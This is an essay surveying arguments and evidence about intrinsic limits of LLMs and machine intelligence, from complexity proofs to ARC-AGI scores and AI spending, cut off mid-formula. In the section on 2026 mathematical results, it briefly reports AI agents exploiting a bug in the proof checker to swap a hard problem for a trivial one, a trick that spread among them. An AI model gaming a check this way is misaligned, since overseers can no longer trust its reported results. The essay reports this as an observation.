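For example, suppose someone swaps five cups around and then asks where each one ended up. A person can answer by following the cups. Most theorists believe that no family of TC⁰ circuits can work out the answer for every number of swaps, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can do it in a single pass once the list of swaps is long enough.

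The theorem does not explain why the models fail at multiplication, because multiplication is in TC⁰. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle express solutions to all the problems they tested. As with the universal approximation theorems, the existence of a solution does not mean training will find it.

Written working changes the picture, because the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next. A model that writes 1,000 tokens has gone through its layers 1,000 times in succession. It can follow the cups by writing down their positions after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much an idealised transformer gains from this:

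| Tokens of working, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Also any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as following the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A model that writes out enough intermediate steps can solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so the limit on a single pass no longer holds. The proof of that limit was correct, but developers got around it with a small change to the system, as happened with the exclusive-or theorem about perceptrons. Carlini lists finite depth among the supposed barriers that LLMs have already partly overcome.

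Binghui Peng and his colleagues studied questions that combine several facts, such as the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father. According to Quanta Magazine, they first proved that a one-layer transformer cannot answer such questions reliably if it has too few parameters for the number of possible facts. In December 2024 they extended the result to transformers with many layers, without relying on any unproved conjecture. For a model of any given size, there are chains of facts too long for it to follow in one pass. They also proved in the same paper that writing out intermediate steps can make such a task exponentially easier. A brain also has a fixed size, so there must be chains of facts too long for a person to follow in her head.

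These proofs do not guarantee that a real model will learn to use its intermediate steps well. Haotian Ye, who proved a related result, warned in Quanta Magazine that the proofs concern what a model could do in theory.

### The proof that every LLM hallucinates

LLMs sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no computable LLM can be entirely free of it. Their method resembles Turing's for the halting problem:

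1. List all the LLMs as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all the possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Assume that every model always finishes its answer.
2. Define the "correct" answer to question sᵢ as the first string that none of the models h₁ to hᵢ gives in reply to it.
3. Then h₁ is wrong about every question, h₂ is wrong about every question from s₂ onwards, and each later model is also wrong about all but finitely many questions.

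The proof is valid, and it would also apply to a superintelligence running on a digital computer and, if human reasoning is computable, to people. But its "correct" answers are correct only because they were defined to disagree with the models, so the proof gives no reason to expect errors about medicine or the capital of Peru.

It also counts any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Most people would not call that a hallucination, and a model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. A model can also look things up or use a calculator. A model with a calculator is still computable, so it would fail on some contrived set of questions, but it would get sums right.

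Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues gave a more practical account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. Kalai and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict that text will be wrong about at least roughly a fifth of birthdays.

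Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests punish it for doing so. They give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from guessing, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should guess only if it is more than 75% sure.

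OpenAI published an example along with the paper. On a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, and it declined to answer about half the questions. The older model scores higher if only right answers count. So a good part of the problem comes from what developers reward, which they can change. A model that rarely hallucinates but often declines to answer might still be less useful than an expert who knows the answer.

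### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models had made written working the main answer to the critics. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how far it went, in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one notch at a time:

- The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
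- River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's bodyguard unless their own is there.
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue counters in a row have to change places.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On easy puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. They still failed at about the same difficulty when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi.

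To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. The table assumes that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down a move:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to write them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
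| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists an AI system as his co-author. He pointed out that models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few to write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. He also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases. When he asked models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, they wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

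Lawsen later said that he had meant the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes. His point about River Crossing is still decisive for the unsolvable puzzles. His point about length explains the failures at 15 discs but not those at 10, where a full solution would have fitted within the length limit several times over. Neither point explains why Claude failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

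*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reports similarly mixed results. The models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. They asked it for one move at a time, gave it only the information needed for that move, and repeated the question until one answer was far enough ahead of the others.

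This is also an answer to the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently, and that the system takes a simple majority vote at every step:

| Steps | One answer per step | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5% | 91% |

A few extra votes are enough to handle ten times as many steps. But voting helps only if the model is usually right and doesn't always make the same errors. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy, so they showed that an LLM can follow a very long procedure, not that it can invent one.

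### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, is probably the best-known researcher who thinks LLMs are a dead end. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

He has given several reasons. One is that errors accumulate as an LLM writes. If each token independently has a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that all n tokens are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. Another is that text carries too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, based on 16,000 waking hours and about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That is some fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest LLMs of the time. He wants machines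 to learn from video and other sensory data, and to build a "world model" that lets them predict the results of their actions and make plans.

The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks, because most of what reaches the eye is repetitive and people born blind grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun also has a poor record on specific predictions. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this, but ChatGPT could explain it before the end of the year.

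LeCun's broader claim could still be right. A system can answer questions about tables and still be very bad at clearing one, and robots remain far behind chatbots. But he does not argue that machine intelligence has an intrinsic limit. He has repeatedly said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, and he left Meta to found a company that is trying to build an alternative to language models.

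### The ARC-AGI tests

If LLMs only match patterns they have seen before, they should fail at problems that are really new. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced a test for this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule such as "fill in every enclosed shape" turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

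ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder rules in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so a player must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people can solve all the games.

| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 0% (2020); GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3 preview, 75.7% and 87.5% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% (2026) |
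| ARC-AGI-2 | Ordinary LLMs, 0%; reasoning models, a few per cent (March 2025) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% (December 2025); Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (early 2026) | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

o3's higher score took about 172 times as much compute as its lower one. Carlini treats the result as evidence against the view that LLMs cannot generalise from a handful of examples, though he notes the expense. By 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro cost only 52 cents per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the public practice puzzles, which shared the test's format but not its rules.

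The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model can still see from earlier turns. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long history. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

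That is the right choice for comparing companies, but the 99.9% score matters more for the question of what machines can do, because an intrinsic limit would have to hold with any harness. The 37-point gap shows how much a low score can depend on the harness. Machines took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, nine months to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-2, and under six months on ARC-AGI-3.

### What LLMs still do badly

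Some of the old weaknesses have survived in a milder form. LLMs still need an enormous number of intermediate steps for exact calculations that a pocket calculator does instantly, and they still make mistakes. Tools largely solve this problem. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models that had learned to add five-digit numbers using a tool also added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. But tool use does not help with long tasks for which no reliable tool exists.

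LLMs also still state falsehoods. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that software could check, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, according to The Next Web. Outside mathematics there is usually no such software, so a person has to check the output.

In March 2025, Carlini thought the last barrier might be producing new knowledge, though he found it hard to say exactly what would count as new. Genewein and colleagues now list results that would be hard to describe entirely as repeating what people already knew: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster methods of multiplying matrices, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI systems found in the Linux operating system.

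Carlini advised anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance what would change their mind. He believed in one himself, reasoning that technologies usually run into trouble when scaled up by many orders of magnitude, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what it would be. Genewein and colleagues also say that the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

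## Arguments that no algorithm can match human intelligence, 2022–2026

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think they can say what the fundamental limit is that Carlini believed in but could not identify. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) argues that AGI is mathematically impossible, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends that argument against its critics. Their argument is the most ambitious recent case for an intrinsic limit because it would apply to every program on every computer.

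### Complex systems and missing models

Landgrebe and Smith call something a logic system if explicit equations capture its behaviour. They contrast this with a complex system, which constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and whose parts keep affecting one another. Its behaviour depends on context, and even the range of states it can be in may change. Complex does not mean complicated. A mechanical watch has many parts but is not complex in this sense, while a bacterium is. Their argument runs:

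1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past do not fix their future behaviour.
3. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate mathematical model of one, either by writing equations or by training a neural network.
4. A computer can only run mathematical models.
5. So no program can reproduce human intelligence.

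The argument does not depend on the speed of computers, because a faster machine does not supply a missing model. It does not depend on a soul either, as Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists.

The second step needs a definition. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

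lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the long-run average along a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. The two are equal for dice, so one die rolled 6,000 times and 6,000 dice each rolled once both average about 3.5. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the long-run average does not exist, and the outcome of a single history can depend on where it started.

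Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on the role of ergodicity in economics. A player stakes everything she has on a fair coin, again and again. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That works out at √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100:

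| Rounds | Average over all players | Typical player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 50 | $1,147 | $7.18 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds only about 14% of the players are ahead, and a few enormous winners account for most of the average.

Valiant's formula for how many examples a machine learner needs, one of the guarantees of learning theory, works only if new cases come from the same source as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because the situations after training will differ from those in the training data. In their view, good results in training and testing therefore guarantee nothing about future performance.

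### Why non-ergodicity is not enough

The coin game is non-ergodic, yet the table above comes from a complete and very simple model of it. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and the odds, and advise the player to stake less. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the game is much simpler than a real complex system and that one cannot generalise from it. But then something other than non-ergodicity must make real systems impossible to model. Ergodic processes can also be unpredictable, as tosses of a fair coin are.

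The argument's important claim is that the world keeps changing in ways that past data do not cover. This is true and a serious practical problem for AI developers. But a system can lose its guarantee of good performance and still perform well. Many people who learned to drive in Ohio cope with traffic in Delhi, though no theorem guarantees that they will.

How good a model has to be depends on its purpose. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature, including the atmosphere, as complex. Nobody has a perfect model of the atmosphere, but computers forecast the weather far better than a person can by looking at the sky. Landgrebe and Smith allow that partial models of complex systems exist, such as an LLM's model of mostly correct grammar. To match people, a machine needs only models as good as people's, which are also partial.

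Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, since almost every long question that someone types into a chatbot is a new sequence. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail at really unfamiliar tasks. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against that too, although a small video game with fixed rules is a much more controlled environment than a street or an office. Landgrebe and Smith cite Apple's puzzle experiments in support, but follow-up work by other researchers had mixed results.

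These critics make a stronger case when they criticise the benchmarks that companies use to advertise progress, though they acknowledge that a flawed benchmark does not show that machines lack the ability it was meant to measure.

### Simulating a brain

The usual objection to any argument of this kind comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. To cover quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted, he had to describe a new machine, the universal quantum computer. The objection has three steps:

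1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as anyone likes, so it can simulate a brain.

A quantum computer may be much faster than an ordinary one at some tasks, but it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine could not eventually compute. The physicist Matthew Fox gives an extreme example in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. If someone encoded a message in quantum particles, threw them into a black hole and decoded the radiation that came out, a Turing machine could still work out the result, provided current physics is right.

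The first of Landgrebe and Smith's three replies is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. This is correct, and Fox also treats his version of it as a postulate that nobody can prove. But if the principle is false because the brain does something that no computer could simulate, some physical process must be beyond computation, and somebody should be able to say which. Penrose proposed such a process, but Landgrebe and Smith do not need one, because they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if people knew its equations and starting state.

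Their second reply is that people will never know these things. Such a simulation would need the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This objection is decisive against copying a brain particle by particle, but much weaker against simulating one in less detail. A person remains just as intelligent from one second to the next even though the molecules in her warm, wet brain jostle constantly, so the exact position of each particle cannot matter much to her intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligence depends on the whole system, and point out that drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain can badly impair intelligence. That shows that some details matter, which nobody disputes, but not that all of them do.

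The third reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open, changing world, and would produce only one possible history of an unpredictable system. But the original brain cannot predict the world either. To match a person's ability, a simulation only has to cope with surprises as well as that person does, and an exact simulation would.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore seem to concede that a machine with human intelligence could exist in principle, but to deny that anyone could build it. If so, they describe a limit on what people can find out rather than on what a machine could do.

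### Whether a machine has to model the brain

The last step of their argument assumes that a machine can have human abilities only if it contains a model of the system that produces those abilities in people. AlphaGo Zero had no model of how Lee Sedol thought, yet it beat the program that had beaten him. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything, and developers train neural networks without a model of how the networks will work.

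Go has fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith could reply that it is a logic system and that success at it shows little. Dialogue is a better test, because they count it among the most important products of human complexity. They had argued in *Synthese* that AI models cannot emulate it, because a conversation keeps creating new contexts and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. This bold prediction has not held up well. LLMs now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters. They may still lack something that people bring to a conversation, but it is getting harder to identify anything this prevents them from doing.

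Landgrebe and Smith hold that people differ from machines because a human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic situations "without any preparation", an ability they define as intelligence. But a child prepares for more than a decade by learning from adults, with a brain that evolution has already adapted to the world. Adults still handle many new situations badly. For example, a driver who skids on ice for the first time often brakes hard, which makes the skid worse. Like machines, people face a changing world and rely on past experience that may not apply.

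The new edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book adds an argument about practical intelligence, the mostly unconscious skill with which people move about and handle things. They say that relevant training data could never be made available. Dreyfus made a similar point about riding a bicycle. "Never" is probably too strong, because a robot can collect its own data by trying things and seeing what happens. But present evidence fits Landgrebe and Smith's view best on this point, since robots are still far behind people at everyday physical tasks.

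### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the mind is a form of computation, and therefore that some program could behave like a person. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a feasible amount of time.

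They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it, without errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program A must be at most K bits long, but she knows that a suitable program of that length exists. And it only has to do slightly better than chance:

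Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, described in n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, it is 1%.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

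Dr Ingenia's method doesn't even have to work every time. It must succeed with a probability that may shrink in the same way.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program answers all such questions correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. Telling perfection from guesswork sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. The rest of the proof goes like this:

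1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets her conditions.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, as if the questions were situations and the answers were behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Do this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, some short program answers all the questions correctly. If it does not, then almost certainly no short program beats guessing.
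5. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, she cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only in undemanding tests. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could build and assemble the pieces quickly, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

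### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. Dr Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour. The proof applies her method to examples from the puzzle, which have nothing to do with people, and assumes that the method will still work. In effect, it requires her method to learn from any data that a computer could generate quickly.

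Nobody can do that, for a reason well known since Valiant's work in the 1980s. Suppose that each situation is a string of bits and the correct behaviour is one bit of an encrypted version of that string. A computer with the secret key can produce millions of examples in a moment, but without the key they look random, and no known method can learn the rule. The theorem correctly rules out a fast method that works on all such data. But human behaviour, unlike encrypted data, is full of patterns; for example, a chess player nearly always makes a legal move.

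Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks machines can do. If we replace human behaviour with the labels on ImageNet's photographs, every step still applies, and the conclusion is that no machine can learn to classify the photographs. AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. The same proof would rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

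He argues more generally that a hard class of problems can contain easy ones. 3-SAT is NP-hard, but if each condition involves only two switches instead of three, a computer can solve the problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy considers how the proof might be repaired. People can carry out algorithms, possibly including encryption, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a cipher. But people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper to do this. Learning becomes easier if the data include their written steps, and deliberately leaving the steps out makes the task artificial, like predicting the messages of someone who uses a secret codebook. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to allow for learners with built-in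 assumptions that suit human behaviour, as convolutional networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy argues that the proof fails to show that machines can't learn to behave like people, but does not claim to have shown that they can.

His objection seems right, and two further facts support it. First, if the mind is a form of computation, then every child learns human-like behaviour from a limited number of examples. Children have a head start from evolution, but developers can give machines a head start too. Second, existing systems seem to meet Dr Ingenia's low standard for written language, although van Rooij and colleagues say they fail to meet it. Writing is human behaviour, and LLMs predict it far better than chance. Chinchilla typically gave the right next token a probability of about 14%, when it had tens of thousands to choose from. No single result could refute the theorem, however, because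 it is about what happens as situations become ever more complicated.

Even a sound proof would have done little to weaken the forecasting argument, because a machine can outperform people without behaving like them, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has suggested a limit much closer to the human level, which grew out of his work on consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) he argues that symbols are not part of physics. The voltage in a chip varies continuously, and it represents a 0 or a 1 only because someone has decided which voltages count as which. Lerchner holds that only a being with experiences can make such decisions, and he concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness but not have it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that his main target is the claim that AI systems can be conscious. Consciousness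 is a separate matter from ability, since a machine without experiences might still be better at physics than anyone alive.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, describe the abstraction barrier as the hypothesis that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts. LLMs take their concepts from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into symbols. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) says, in a discussion of Kant, that new concepts matter because they make new thoughts possible as well as summarising known patterns. If Lerchner is right, an LLM might recombine human ideas faster than any person and remember far more of them, but never add a really new one. Its high scores would show that it had mastered what people already know.

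Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as developers use today, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right that a model trained only on books from Newton's time could not have produced general relativity, but no person of that time could have either. More than two centuries separate Newton's *Principia* of 1687 from general relativity in 1915, and thousands of people contributed to physics in between. They also made new observations. Astronomers found only in the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so a model trained on older books would not have had this evidence. A fairer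 test would be whether the model could derive a law of gravitation from Kepler's description of the planets' orbits, as Newton did.

Some machines seem to have formed concepts that nobody gave them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in the self-taught AlphaZero that were new to human players, then taught some of them to grandmasters. On a much smaller scale, *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), by Ried, Eva and colleagues, presents a simple learning program that can infer that its surroundings have properties it cannot observe directly, and can use what it has inferred in new situations. Ried and colleagues count this as having abstract concepts, under their own definition.

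Lerchner could reply that people had already turned chess into symbols for AlphaZero, with 64 squares and a list of legal moves. The barrier he describes concerns concepts like force, which people had to extract from ordinary experience. So AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can form new concepts within a world that people have described for it, but weaker evidence that one can do so in the physical world.

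Genewein and colleagues discuss two ways past the barrier. Even if no single AI system could exceed the human level, millions of them working together might achieve far more than any human organisation. Developers could also train systems by letting them act in the world and learn from raw sensor data, as people do, instead of mainly from text. If that works, the barrier applies only to the way developers now train LLMs. Machine intelligence might then grow only as fast as experimental science, rather than as fast as computing.

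### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics offers another test of whether machines can produce new ideas, and it does not require laboratories. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced in 2026. The table adds the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and shows how far people or software had checked each result:

| Result | State of checking |
|---|---|
| A proof about the equations of fluid flow, from OpenAI | Genewein and colleagues list it without mentioning an independent check |
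| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Accepted by Aaronson, still under examination by other experts |
| A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from OpenAI | Software can check one version, but people did not yet seem to understand it in October |
| A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers | Its proposer, Turturean, wrote it in a form that software can check |
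| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Software can check many of the proofs, but not all |

The fluid-flow proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. If it is correct, an outside force that pushes on a fluid in the right way can make quantities such as the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time.

Most of the software-checked proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. This check can catch errors that referees miss in ordinary peer review. But Lean does not check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so a person still has to read the statement. The checking software can also have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread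 quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

Judging whether any of these proofs gets past the abstraction barrier is harder than judging whether it is correct. People had posed the problems in human terms, and a new proof can consist entirely of familiar ideas combined in an unfamiliar way. Better evidence would be mathematicians adopting a definition from a machine's proof for their own work. Nobody can look for such a definition in the Unique Games proof until somebody understands it. But experts had failed for more than twenty years to settle either the Unique Games Conjecture or the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the results hold up, machines have done better than people on both problems, whether or not they needed new concepts.

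## Spending and measured capability gains, 2023–2026

The first two premises of the forecasting argument concern how fast machines are improving in general and whether spending on them is still growing. A few famous proofs are not enough evidence for either. Both premises were true at the end of 2026, but the capability figures are harder to interpret than the spending figures.

### What the technology companies spend

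The best public measure of spending is the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, meaning their spending on land, buildings, computers and other things that last for years. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. This was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Tom's Hardware, using figures from the Financial Times, put the 2025 total at $410 billion.

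| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026 (plans as of October) | $720–740 billion | about 78% |

These totals don't measure spending on AI research. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion that quarter went to AWS, its cloud-computing business, and Amazon also spends money on warehouses. Companies will use many of the new computers to answer customers' questions rather than to train new models. The totals also leave out researchers' salaries.

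The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported that in 2024 private investment in American AI companies was $109 billion and private AI investment worldwide rose by almost 45%. Adding this investment to the capital expenditure would count some money twice, because AI companies spend much of what they raise on renting computers from the same four firms.

As spending rose, the companies' free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to late 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle borrowed $218 billion on the bond market in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

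Investors have started to object. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value on one day in October after reporting their results, although Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) points to slower growth in the advertising and retail businesses that pay for much of the building. Funders withdrew from AI in the 1970s and 1980s after smaller disappointments. Spending would probably take longer to fall this time, because the companies have signed contracts that commit them for years, including $924 billion of future purchases by Google.

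### Growth in effective compute

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. That is nearly fourfold growth a year, about the same rate as in the decade before.

Algorithms have improved as well. The compute needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet has fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. Effective compute counts such a saving as if it were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors together:

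1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to 10. The table shows what happens if investment grows more slowly, with the other two factors unchanged:

| Yearly change in investment | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, the trend of the past decade | 11.25-fold | 2.9 |
| 1.7-fold, like the four companies' spending since 2024 | 7.7-fold | 3.4 |
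| No growth | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
| Falls by half | 2.25-fold | 8.5 |

So progress need not stop when investment stops growing. But the table probably understates how much it would slow, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on large computers. If they could not buy more computers, the factor of 3 would probably fall too. The factor could also be higher than 3, since one recent estimate puts it at 6.

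Effective compute is also only an input. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities grow in proportion to it or much more slowly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One test can't follow progress for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. In outline, it assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

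1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

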